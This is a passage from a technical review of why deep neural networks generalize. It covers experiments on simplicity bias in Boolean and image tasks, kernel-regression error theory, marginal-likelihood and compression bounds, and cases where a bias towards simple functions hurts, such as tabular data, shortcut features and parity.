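To test the formula, the researchers compared its predictions with the complexities of the functions that training found. They used three targets, several sizes of training set and both networks, with 1,000 combinations of initial weights and training sets each time. As the training set grew, the data factor narrowed around the complexity of the target, and the complexities of the learned functions generally followed the predictions for both networks. Using the best function or the best 50 instead of the best five hardly changed the predictions.

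Mingard and colleagues say that the formula captures the "dominant trends" in these results. They first compared its predictions with the results by eye, and added statistical tests and comparisons of averages and standard deviations after a reviewer had asked for them twice, according to the *Peer Review File* published with the paper. The formula predicts only the complexity of the functions that training finds, and two functions of the same complexity can make very different numbers of errors. Even so, the agreement is hard to explain without both factors, since neither the prior nor the data factor involves any trained network.

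The formula leaves out the optimizer, so its success is also evidence that gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability, as the earlier comparison with random sampling suggested. To check this further, the researchers approximated random sampling by training only the last layer of networks with 16,384 units per layer. The results closely matched those of the ordinary small networks trained by gradient descent.

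### Handwritten digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues also trained fully connected tanh networks, with two to ten hidden layers of 200 units, on 1,000 images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR10. They trained each network until it labelled every training image correctly. On both datasets, the error on new images rose as they increased σ_w or added layers. Both changes move a tanh network further into the chaotic regime.

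The researchers measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, as in the earlier work on random image networks. They drew 20,000 random ten-layer networks and recorded the labels each one gave to 1,000 MNIST images. Doubling σ_w from 1 to 2 made functions with a high ratio much more common.

To vary the complexity of the data, they trained 1,000 networks on MNIST with the correct labels, then repeated this with 25% and 50% of the training labels corrupted. With correct labels, the networks with the stronger bias made significantly fewer errors. This difference shrank as more labels were corrupted, just as it did for complex Boolean targets.

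The image results are less conclusive than the Boolean ones. The researchers changed the labels only for MNIST, and for CIFAR10 they varied only the network. They couldn't test the formula on images because there are far too many possible labellings to calculate the data factor, so they relied on the resemblance between the image and Boolean results. They also had no measure of complexity for image functions that was independent of the network, and they relied on earlier research for the claim that MNIST and CIFAR10 are relatively simple.

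### Objections to the experiment

One of the journal's reviewers rejected the paper twice, mainly because the task and network were "extremely unrealistic". The reviewer said that nobody uses such a network in practice and that the title should refer only to ten-layer networks on seven Boolean variables. Mingard and colleagues replied that they chose a small system for the same reason that physicists study the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows pointing up or down. The model omits most details of real magnets but reproduces the behaviour physicists want to explain. Their network can represent every function of seven bits and can be made to overfit, so the puzzle of why networks generalize when they could overfit still applies to it.

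They also added a test with 128-bit inputs, for which there are 2^(2^128) possible functions. An ordinary network generalized on simple targets, a network with slightly larger σ_w didn't generalize at all, and neither generalized on complex targets. This answers the objection about input size well. But a function of 128 bits has too many outputs to write down, so no one can check the formula for P(K|S) on this task in the same way. The reviewer did not change their mind, but two others recommended publication.

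The researchers found that P(K) stays approximately flat for weight spreads below 1, and that in a ten-layer network it starts to change appreciably at about 1.5. The flat prior therefore doesn't depend on setting the spread to exactly 1. Engineers don't normally use spreads as large as 8, so the experiment shows what happens when the bias is too weak, but not that practical networks ever have this problem.

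Changing σ_w may also affect generalization in ways other than through the simplicity bias. In ReLU networks, σ_w hardly affects the bias, yet networks trained to minimize the squared difference between outputs and labels generalized worse as σ_w increased. Those trained with cross-entropy loss, which the main experiment uses, continued to do well. The researchers attribute the difference to the scale of the weights in the last layer, which matters more for squared error. Using cross-entropy in the main experiment therefore removes at least one other effect of σ_w, though perhaps not all of them. The best evidence that the simplicity bias is responsible for the results is that P(K), measured before training, predicts them for both settings.

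Lempel–Ziv complexity also doesn't always agree with the network's own bias, which favours some simple functions and almost excludes others. In a five-bit version of the task, Mingard and colleagues compared two targets, the pattern 0011 repeated eight times and the pattern 1001 repeated eight times. The first function copies the fourth bit of the input, and the second outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal. Both have short descriptions, but the second didn't appear once in 100 million random networks. On parity, another simple function, networks could do worse than guessing.

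Lempel–Ziv complexity, the stand-in measure, also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. A complicated order would make simple functions look complex, although a full description would then have to include the order. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other measures, the balance between zeros and ones and an estimate of the length of the shortest Boolean expression, and found the same main differences between the networks. The results are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of Lempel–Ziv complexity. When the preprint appeared, no one had made a similar comparison of measures for image datasets.

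### Two questions about generalization

The experiment addresses only why networks generalize at all, which Mingard and colleagues call the first-order question. Engineers mostly work on the second-order question of how to improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well, by changing the architecture, training settings or data augmentation.

Kernel methods and Gaussian processes are the main reason for keeping the questions apart. They too can memorize random labels and still predict well on standard datasets, and their test error also falls as their capacity grows past the point of perfect fit. Many of them don't use stochastic gradient descent, so special properties of this optimizer can't be the whole answer to the first question. One reviewer argued that kernel theory had already largely answered that question, because it lets us calculate a kernel's error from how well the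 kernel matches the target. Mingard and colleagues replied that such calculations don't explain why a kernel and a task match, and that explaining this requires looking at all the functions a learner could have found but didn't.

Optimizer settings are a typical second-order influence on generalization. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Nitish Keskar and colleagues, who found that training with small batches of examples could improve accuracy by up to 5% compared with large batches. Later researchers suggested that the gain came from the extra training steps that smaller batches allow. A 5% gain is very valuable to an engineer, but networks trained either way avoid the severe overfitting that classical theory predicts.

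The researchers also count feature learning, the development of new internal features during training, as a second-order effect. In replies to reviewers, they described experiments in which networks trained to distinguish C classes often reduced their last layer to C independent patterns of activity. Other networks kept more than C patterns, but fewer than the layer could hold. An infinitely wide network in the regime without feature learning keeps all the patterns it starts with and learns only how much weight to give each one. It typically does slightly worse than the others, but all three kinds generalize reasonably well.

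This classification depends on the task. On the random hierarchy model, where lazy networks faced the curse of dimensionality, feature learning is part of the answer to the first-order question. The Boolean experiment can't show this because a task with 128 inputs is too small for the difference between lazy and feature-learning networks to matter much. Mingard and colleagues expect feature learning to help explain why networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the initial bias towards simple functions.

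## Can the match between data and network be measured?

Mingard and colleagues could combine the network's bias and the data in one formula because a task with seven input bits is small enough to search. For photographs, researchers need quantities that depend on both the network and the data but don't require a list of functions. The most exact theory of this kind covers kernel methods.

### The error of kernel regression

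A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts a number for a new input by adding up its similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a weight fitted to the training labels. An infinitely wide network in the lazy regime makes the same predictions as kernel regression, with a kernel that depends on the architecture. If all the layers are trained, the kernel is called the neural tangent kernel.

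Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average error with a technique from the physics of disordered materials. It splits the target into the kernel's eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction φ keeps its shape when we replace its value at each input by an average over all inputs, weighted by their similarity:

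∫ K(x, x′) φ(x′) p(x′) dx′ = η φ(x).

Here p is the distribution of inputs, and the scaling factor η is the eigenvalue. If the inputs are points on a circle, and similarity falls off with the angle between them as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 29 degrees, the eigenfunctions are waves around the circle. Averaging reduces a wave with one cycle per turn to 88% of its height and a wave with five cycles to 4%, so the one-cycle wave's eigenvalue is about 20 times the five-cycle wave's.

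Let v_ρ be the part of the target's variance that comes from eigenfunction number ρ, and let P be the number of training examples. If the labels have no noise and the method fits them exactly, the mean squared error on new inputs is

E = A · Σ v_ρ (1 − L_ρ)², with L_ρ = Pη_ρ / (κ + Pη_ρ).

L_ρ is the fraction of component ρ that the method recovers on average. The factor A equals 1/(1 − ΣL_ρ²/P) and doesn't depend on the target. The number κ is the same for every eigenfunction, and its value makes the fractions L_ρ add up to P, so each extra example raises their total by one. The fractions are always highest for the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. Canatar and colleagues call this preference spectral bias.

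Suppose a kernel has ten strong eigenfunctions and 910 weak ones, whose eigenvalues are 81 times smaller. With 100 examples, Pη/κ is 9 for the strong eigenfunctions and 1/9 for the weak ones, so the method learns 0.9 of each strong component and 0.1 of each weak one. These fractions add up to 10 × 0.9 + 910 × 0.1 = 100, the number of examples. If one target is a strong eigenfunction and another, with the same variance, is a weak one, the unlearned parts are 0.1² = 1% and 0.9² = 81% of the variance. Multiplying by the factor A, about 1.21, gives final errors of 1.2% and 98%. Always predicting the average would give an error of 100%, so the method does barely better than that on the second target, even though the kernel, the inputs and the number of examples are the same for both.

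### Task–model alignment

Canatar and colleagues measure how well a target suits a kernel by C(ρ), the share of the target's variance in the ρ eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. They call this task–model alignment. In the example, C(10) is 1 for the first target and 0 for the second. A target with half its variance in each group has a C(10) of 0.5 and an error of about 49%. If one target has a higher C(ρ) than another on the same inputs at every ρ, its error as a share of its variance is lower for every number of training examples.

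The eigenvalues depend on the kernel and the distribution of inputs, but not on the labels. Randomizing the labels of 50,000 photographs leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but spreads the target's variance almost evenly over 50,000 components, so the ten leading components would hold about 0.02% of the variance.

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST with the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. Telling zeros from ones took fewer examples than telling eights from nines, and the predicted errors closely matched the measured ones. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but C(ρ) rose faster for zeros and ones. When they compared MNIST with CIFAR10, using a different kernel in which similarity falls off with distance as a bell curve, the eigenvalues were again similar and most of the difference was in C(ρ).

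Noise of variance σ² in the labels adds (A − 1)σ² to the error, and A becomes very large as the number of examples P approaches the number of eigenfunctions the kernel can use. Suppose the kernel has 100 eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues, the target has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.1. The error is 0.6 with 50 examples, rises to 1.0 with 90 and falls to 0.1 with 200. Parts of the target that the kernel can't express also act like noise, so when the match is poor, adding examples can increase the error.

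Using the formula requires knowing the target's components. Canatar and colleagues calculated these from the labelled datasets, so the formula explains a kernel's error but can't predict it from a small training set alone. The theory also applies only to squared error, whereas most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss.

The larger limitation is that the theory assumes the eigenfunctions don't change during training, so it applies only to lazy networks, which did badly on the random hierarchy model. For a feature-learning network, the alignment of the initial kernel measures the match before training and may be a poor guide to the match that training produces.

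### The probability of fitting the training set

The 2018 bound by Valle Pérez and colleagues depends on both the network and the labels, because it is calculated from the probability that a randomly drawn network labels every training example correctly. Statisticians call this probability the marginal likelihood, written P(S) for a training set S.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, proved a version that applies to nearly every function a random sampler might return, whereas the earlier one covered only their average error. Draw a function at random from those that fit m training examples with two possible labels, in proportion to its prior probability. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and 1 − γ over the function, its error ε satisfies

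−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (m − 1).

As in the earlier version, P(S) = 2^(−m) gives no useful guarantee. If P(S) is 2^(−0.1m), the maximum error is 1 − 2^(−0.1), or about 7%. For 10,000 examples and δ = γ = 0.01, the remaining terms add less than 0.2 percentage points. P(S) is then 2^(−1,000), which is tiny but still 2^9,000 times the probability of a typical labelling of 10,000 images.

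P(S) is related to the error because it is a product. Let q_i be the probability that a random network that fits the first i − 1 examples also labels the next one correctly. Then

P(S) = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_m,

and 1 − q_i is the network's chance of a mistake after i − 1 examples. When mistakes are rare, ln(1/P(S))/m is roughly the average error over all the training sets from size 0 to size m − 1. The bound is therefore loose partly because it includes errors from when the network had seen little data. Valle-Pérez and Louis worked out how loose it is if the error shrinks as m^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. For large m, the bound is then proportional to the true error, and if the chance of a mistake doesn't vary too much between inputs, the ratio is 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the bound is twice the error.

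This average can also rank two networks wrongly. Suppose one network has an error of 5% from the first example to the thousandth, while another guesses for 100 examples and then has an error of 1%. The second is better after 1,000 examples, but its guaranteed maximum error is about 7.5%, compared with about 5% for the first, because its early guesses reduce P(S) so much. More generally, *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) accepts that one can construct bounds that improve as the marginal likelihood rises, but concludes that the tightest bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection with either the marginal likelihood or generalization.

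### Tests on many networks

Valle-Pérez and Louis compared the bound with the measured error for 19 architectures on five image datasets, merging the classes in each dataset into two. The architectures ranged from fully connected networks to the deep convolutional networks ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They trained each network until it had no training errors, using training sets of many sizes, and ran over 1,000 experiments in all.

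The error generally fell as a power of the training set size. The exponent depended mostly on the dataset and correlated well with the bound's exponent. In one fully connected network, the bound reproduced a sudden drop in error on handwritten letters between 4,000 and 15,000 examples, though such close agreement was unusual. With 15,000 training images, the bound tended to be lower for the architectures that generalized better.

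The bound also reflected individual design choices. On 1,000 images of Japanese characters, a convolutional network that averaged the responses in each small patch had the lowest error, followed by one with max-pooling and then one with neither, and the bound ranked them in the same order. The comparison with random sampling suggested that the map explains why networks generalize at all, and these results suggest that it also explains some of the differences between architectures. The differences were small, however, and Valle-Pérez and Louis couldn't tell whether the remaining disagreements came from the theory or from their approximations of P(S).

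The calculation of P(S) uses a Gaussian process, so the results don't show the effect of a network's width. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of examples, which makes training sets much larger than 100,000 impractical. The bound also can't show the effect of the optimizer.

### Measures that use the trained weights

Most other proposed measures of generalization use the weights of the trained network. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis, 2025) tests how such measures respond to small changes in training. One popular measure, the path norm, combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. For a ResNet-50 trained on small sets of clothing images, the path norm was about 10^5 with one optimizer and about 0.1 with another at the same learning rate, although the test error was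 nearly the same. Lowering the second optimizer's learning rate raised the path norm to 10^5 or more.

Part of the problem is that many modern networks compute the same function when the weights in some layers are multiplied by a constant. Zhang and Louis proved that, in such networks, changing the training schedule can make the weights grow enormously while the function stays the same at every step. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights then changes, even though the network's predictions don't.

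A measure can also be stable without reflecting the data. One of the best-regarded weight-based measures hardly changed with the optimizer, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR10, whose test errors are very different. The marginal-likelihood bound ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked how quickly the error fell with more data. It depends on the function instead of the weights, so rescaling the weights without changing the function doesn't affect it.

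Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that this stability comes from leaving things out, since a bound calculated from a Gaussian process may only describe how well the Gaussian process itself does on the data. They reply that they use the bound as a reference point, and they accept that it can't capture feature learning, which strongly affects learning curves on some datasets. The marginal likelihood, at least as researchers currently calculate it, therefore has much the same limitation as task–model alignment.

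### Compressing trained networks

Compression bounds start from a trained network, so they can account for feature learning. Like the bound that Goldblum and colleagues used, they add the network's training error to a term that grows with the length of its description, so getting a tight bound depends on finding a short description.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, shortened the description in three steps:

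1. They wrote the weights as θ = θ₀ + Mw, where θ₀ is the random starting point, M is a fixed random matrix, and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Training changes only w. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild θ₀ and M, so the description doesn't have to include them.
2. They rounded each number in w to one of a few levels and adjusted the levels during training.
3. They encoded the result with shorter codes for the levels that came up most often.

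They repeated this with different lengths of w and kept the one that gave the best bound, adding a small penalty to the bound to account for the search. The table shows the results, which hold with 95% confidence. In the last column, θ₀ is a network trained on a different set of images, and the description covers only the changes from it.

| Dataset | Size of the description (kilobytes) | Guaranteed maximum error from a random start | Guaranteed maximum error from a pretrained start |
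|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.8 | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 1.2 | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 4.1 | 94.6% | 81.3% |

The sizes are for the random start. Guessing gives an error of 90% on the first three datasets and 99% on CIFAR-100, so all of these guarantees are better than guessing, but the one for CIFAR-100 is only slightly better.

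### What happens when the data lose their structure

Lotfi and colleagues then altered CIFAR10 and recalculated the bounds for a convolutional network and an MLP, each with 500,000 parameters. On the original images, the convolutional network had the shorter description and the better bound.

Shuffling the pixels made the convolutional network much harder to compress and its bound worse than the MLP's, but had no effect on the MLP. The shuffled images contain the same information about their classes as the originals, so the convolutional network did worse because the images no longer matched its design.

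When they shuffled the labels instead, every bound was 100% for both networks. A short w couldn't fit the labels, and a w long enough to fit them took more space than the labels did. Goldblum and colleagues' theorem about random labels implies this is unavoidable.

In a similar comparison on a rotated version of MNIST, networks designed to respond consistently when an image rotates were easier to compress than ordinary ones and had better bounds. The choice of optimizer mattered much less. On CIFAR10, one network's bound was 74.7% with stochastic gradient descent and 75.3% with gradient descent on the whole training set.

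### How much the compression bounds explain

Lotfi and colleagues got much tighter bounds on test error, such as 16.6% on CIFAR10, by training θ₀ on part of the dataset and using only the rest to calculate the bound. But they argue that such bounds explain little, because almost all the learning happens before the bound applies. The calculation then amounts to testing a finished network on held-out examples.

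Even the bounds in the table depend heavily on training error. By the formula in Goldblum and colleagues' paper, a description of 1.2 kilobytes adds about 26 percentage points to the training error for 50,000 images. The method behind the table uses a tighter formula, which adds less, so the compressed CIFAR10 network must mislabel at least about a third of its training images. Zhang and Louis make the same criticism. In their measurements, the compressed networks' training error was large and grew towards the test error with more data, while the description length stayed almost flat. They think the bound mostly measures how good the compression is, not why the original network generalizes. But the descriptions in the table are longer for harder datasets, so their lengths do reflect something about the data.

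The same difficulty appears on ImageNet. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) guaranteed a test error of at most 96.5%, and estimated that the bound would be sharp for a network that had 90% training accuracy and could be described in 30 kilobytes. Lotfi and colleagues reduced the description from 358 to 46 kilobytes, but the bound only fell to about 94%, because their compressed network fits the training images far less well than that estimate assumed.

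The bounds also cover only the compressed network, not the one an engineer would use. They are tighter for smaller networks, although larger ones usually generalize better. Lotfi and colleagues claim only that compressible networks generalize, not that a network must be compressible to generalize.

### A theorem about data from short programs

These bounds measure the match between data and a network that have already been chosen. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2024) instead assumes that a short program produced the labels and proves that a particular learner will generalize.

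The programs handle whole numbers, using addition, comparisons, if-statements and loops that repeat a limited number of times. One example tests whether n is prime by checking every pair of numbers from 2 to n to see whether they multiply to n. The learner is the ReLU network with the shortest description among those that fit the training data. A description lists the weights in binary, with a special symbol for repetition.

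The proof counts networks:

1. Any program with L statements and V variables, whose values never exceed B, can be turned into a network that gives the same answers. A loop becomes a block of layers repeated many times, so the description only has to include the block once. The description has at most s symbols, where s is proportional to L³V² ln B.
2. The description uses a small fixed alphabet, so the number of networks with at most s symbols is at most exponential in s.
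3. The program's network fits the training data, so the shortest network that fits also has at most s symbols.
4. If two networks disagree on a fraction ε or more of the inputs, they agree on n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. With enough examples, it is unlikely that any two networks on the list agree on the training data but disagree this often.

The shortest network therefore has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is

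n = (c·L³V² ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where c is a constant. This resembles the bound for the Boolean learners with a complexity limit, but nobody has to set the limit here.

The prime-testing program has 11 statements and nine variables, and its values reach N² for inputs up to N. About one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answered "not prime" would have an error of 1/ln N. The shortest network beats this if n is much larger than (ln N)². L³V² is about 108,000, so this advantage appears only for very large N. For numbers up to 10^30, an error of 0.1% takes about 15 billion examples if c is 1, a negligible share of the possible inputs. For numbers up to a million, the formula requires more examples than there are numbers.

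Chatterjee and Sudijono also allow a fraction ρ of the training labels to be wrong. A network can fit these labels by adding a few layers to store each one, so its description grows in proportion to the number of wrong labels. The error on new examples is at most proportional to ρ, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. The constant of proportionality grows with ln B, so the bound is useful only if wrong labels are rare, in which case a network can memorize them and still generalize.

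The theorem assumes that a short program produced the labels, or nearly all of them, and that the learner picks the shortest network that fits them. If the labels were random, the shortest network would have to store them, so its description would grow as fast as the training set, and there would be too many possible networks to guarantee anything. If the learner could return any network that fits, the length of the network's description would have no limit, and the argument would fail at the third step, however simple the program.

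It is easy to construct an example that satisfies the first assumption, but the assumption is hard to check for photographs because nobody knows a short program that recognizes dogs. The second doesn't hold for ordinary training. Chatterjee and Sudijono offer no way to find the shortest network except trying them all, and their theorem doesn't cover gradient descent. They suggest that a proof that gradient descent typically finds networks of low complexity could lead to practical guarantees, and they cite the 2023 experiments by Mingard and colleagues as part of the motivation.

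## Where does a bias towards simple functions hurt?

If generalization depends on a match between the network's bias and the data, networks should fail when the target isn't simple in the way they favour. Researchers have found such failures on tables of mixed measurements, data with an easy shortcut, the parity function and some problems with noisy labels. Most of these failures limit how far the simplicity account applies, but parity shows that a common way of stating the account is wrong.

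### Tables of mixed measurements

Many practical datasets are tables, with a row for each customer or house and columns for quantities such as age or price. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared four kinds of neural network with three methods that each combine many decision trees. The comparison covered 45 such datasets, with at most 10,000 training rows from each. A decision tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions about single columns, such as whether age is above 40, and predicts the same value for every row in a final group. The researchers tried about 400 settings of each method on each dataset, and the tree methods beat the networks whether the comparison used a few of those settings or all of them.

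To find out why, they altered the datasets. In one test, they replaced the training labels with averages over similar rows. A little smoothing clearly reduced the trees' accuracy but barely affected the networks, which suggests that the trees had been using irregular patterns that the networks never learned.

Removing the least important half of the columns hardly changed the accuracy of one tree method, which means that many columns contain little information. When the researchers added columns of random numbers, MLP-like networks fell further behind the tree methods, much as Chollet's small network lost accuracy on MNIST. The researchers also applied random rotations, which replace every column with a weighted mixture of all of them. A rotation preserves the information, but a column that held only age now combines age with everything else. The rotations didn't change the accuracy of a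 ResNet (here an MLP with extra connections that skip layers), but they made the tree methods less accurate than the networks.

Grinsztajn and colleagues connect these two tests through a theorem by Andrew Ng. If rotating the data makes no difference to a learner, the number of examples it needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. A tree examines one column at a time, so it can leave out the irrelevant ones.

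Only the smoothing test concerns simplicity. The rotation test concerns another part of the network's bias, but it directly supports the need for a match between the bias and the data, because trees do better on the same rows in one set of coordinates and networks do better in another. The benchmark also excludes tables on which a linear model scored within 5% of both a ResNet and a tree method, so it leaves out many of the simplest targets, on which the networks' bias would do little harm. Whether trees or networks do better on tables remains unsettled. *OmniTabBench* (2026) notes that earlier studies used different and rather small collections of tables, and pretrained networks have since been added to the comparison.

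### Searching for a better bias

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, asked which bias would suit each task best. *Neural Redshift* (2024), an earlier paper by Teney and others, had traced the simplicity bias of ordinary networks to their ReLU units, so the researchers searched for better activation functions. They represented an activation function as a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with this function fixed, and an outer loop moved the points to reduce the error on held-out examples. Each round started with new random weights and a new split of the data. The researchers then trained new networks with the finished function in the usual way.

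They measured a network's complexity by its total variation, which is how much its output rises and falls along a straight path between two training examples. They corrected this measure so that a linear function scores zero.

ReLUs were close to optimal for classifying images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The learned functions were only slightly better, and only on SVHN and CIFAR10. A search that started from a ReLU ended at a smooth variant that closely resembled the widely used GeLU, while one that started from zero found wavy functions that did about as well.

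The result changed when the network had to output the class as a single number from 0 to 9. This is harder because the output must sometimes change sharply between similar pictures. In Fashion-MNIST, for example, T-shirts are class 0 and shirts are class 6. The table shows the percentage of test images for which the output rounded to the right class.

| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10 |
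|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on the same dataset | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Learned on Fashion-MNIST | 64.3 | 75.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Learned on all four datasets | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

The networks with learned activation functions were more complex than the ReLU networks, and the more complex networks tended to be more accurate on this task. The activation function learned on images of clothing also did better than ReLUs on CIFAR10 but lost more than 12 percentage points on MNIST, so a bias that helps on one dataset can hurt on another.

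Teney and colleagues also tested 16 of the tables that Grinsztajn and colleagues collected. ReLU networks generally did worse than trees, but learned activation functions closed the gap. Networks that learned a separate function for each column did best and sometimes beat the trees. Their predictions changed abruptly at particular values of single columns, as a tree's do. The level of complexity that gave the best accuracy varied from table to table, and ReLU networks did well on the tables where it was low.

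The remaining tasks were 22 problems in arithmetic and algebra, such as modular addition. Average accuracy on them was 19.9% for ReLU networks, 54.0% for networks with activation functions learned on single tasks, and 61.5% for networks with one activation function learned on all 22. For addition modulo 27, networks with learned activation functions trained about ten times as fast as ReLU networks. The activation functions learned for addition looked like sine waves, which suits the trigonometric method that researchers found inside networks trained on a similar problem.

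These results show that ReLU networks can fail because they lack a suitable bias, even when they have enough capacity and training examples. They don't show that anyone could have chosen the better bias in advance, because the search used labelled examples from the task. Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias is very effective on average but not best for every task. Even for images, the effect of the bias may depend on the task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) aims to separate the role of the bias across different types of image classification.

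### Shortcuts

A dataset often allows several ways to predict the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR10 photograph, so that either was enough to tell the classes apart. One class paired 0s with cars and the other paired 1s with trucks. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, but when trained on the combined images, it and three other networks used only the digits. Replacing the photographs with randomly chosen ones barely changed the networks' outputs, while replacing the digits at random reduced their accuracy to chance.

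These networks were 100% accurate on new images from the same source, so they generalized in the usual sense. They would fail only if the source changed so that digits no longer appeared with the right vehicles. This result is compatible with the simplicity account, but it shows that the simplest function that fits the training data may not be the one an engineer wanted.

In a second experiment, the preference for simplicity also hurt accuracy on data from the same source as the training data. Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to predict the label from that feature as well as possible. Each input had 50 numbers. The sign of the first number gave the label except in a noisy region near zero, so that number could predict at most 95% of labels. Each of the other 49 fell into one of seven bands, and the label alternated from band to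 band, so any one of them could predict every label, but only with a boundary of six pieces.

Networks with one or two hidden layers scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples and used none of the 49 perfect features. Tuning the optimizer's settings didn't help. The same networks reached 100% when the first number was removed, so they were able to learn the complex features. For a simpler version of the task with two informative features, gradient descent provably puts nearly all of the weight on the one with the straight boundary.

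It is less clear how common such extreme reliance is outside the laboratory. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence came from partly artificial datasets, whose features are easy to define. The preference also depends on the network's design. On similar collages with ten classes, Teney and colleagues found that a ReLU network did no better than chance when only the photographs gave the answer, but that other activation functions could steer the network towards either the digits or the photographs. With enough training, however, the networks again relied mainly on the digits.

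### How much data it takes to abandon a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from one feature to another. They treat learning as a search for the shortest message of the kind that Goldblum and colleagues used, which describes a rule and then adds whatever the rule leaves out about the labels. For N examples its length is L + Nℓ, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and ℓ is the average number of extra bits for each label. A simple rule 1 and a more accurate but more complex rule 2 give messages of equal length when

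N = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

With fewer examples the simple rule gives the shorter message, and with more the complex rule does.

Their test used coloured digits, and the label was whether the digit was at least 5. In one setting, the colour agreed with the label 75% of the time, while the shape always determined it. A rule based on colour then needs about 0.81 extra bits per label, while a perfect rule based on shape needs none. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, the learner would switch from colour to shape after about 1,230 examples. The switch comes later when the shortcut is more reliable. If the colour agreed with the label 90% of the time, the colour rule would need only 0.47 extra bits per label, and the learner would switch after about 2,130 examples.

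To estimate L for a feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on increasing numbers of examples in which only that feature predicted the label, and added up the extra bits needed before the network had fully learned it. This resembles the marginal likelihood, which also adds up the penalties for early mistakes. They then trained networks on the full data and recorded the training set size at which the networks' main feature changed. Across all settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

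More data can also lead a network to rely on a worse feature. In another setting, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. They coloured the digits by one of two opposite rules and added to each image one of 100 small patterns that indicated which rule applied. A network that memorized which rule each pattern indicated could work out every label from the pattern and the colour. With moderate amounts of data, networks relied mainly on shape. With more data they switched to the patterns, which would be useless on images without them. The preference for simplicity had kept the networks on shape, the feature people would want them to use, when there was less data.

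The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while. The test involved only small networks and toy images. It also measures simplicity by how quickly the network learns a feature, so it can predict which of the competing features the network will use but not explain why one of them is simple for a network. The evidence on shortcuts limits the simplicity account, since the same bias can help or hurt depending on the amount of data and on which features are simple.

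### Parity

Some versions of parity count only a chosen subset of the n input bits. Specifying the subset takes n bits, while specifying an arbitrary function of n bits takes 2^n. For 30 inputs, that is 30 bits compared with about a billion.

Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve a system of linear equations, easily learns a parity from clean examples, in polynomial time for any n. Suppose there are three input bits, and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1 and 111 with label 0. The first and third examples differ only in the last bit and have different labels, so the last bit must be selected. The second example then rules out the middle bit, so the first example shows that the first bit is selected.

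Gradient descent gets no comparable signal. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that misses just one relevant bit is no better than a coin toss. Each step depends on correlations between the labels and quantities inside the network. For any such quantity, the squares of its correlations with all 2^n parities of n bits add up to at most 1, so a typical correlation is only about 2^(−n/2). For 30 bits this is about one in 33,000, and distinguishing such a small correlation from chance takes roughly a billion examples.

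*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) prove that gradient descent with random initial weights and a small amount of noise in each step can't learn an unknown parity in a polynomial number of steps. This holds even if the network only has to do slightly better than guessing.

The simplicity that networks favour is therefore different from having a short program. Parity has a short program, but changing any relevant bit flips its output, so it is one of the most complex functions by measures based on smoothness, such as total variation or the number of straight pieces in a boundary. It is a counterexample to the claim that networks learn any function with a short program, but it doesn't contradict the bound that Dingle and colleagues derived, which is only an upper limit.

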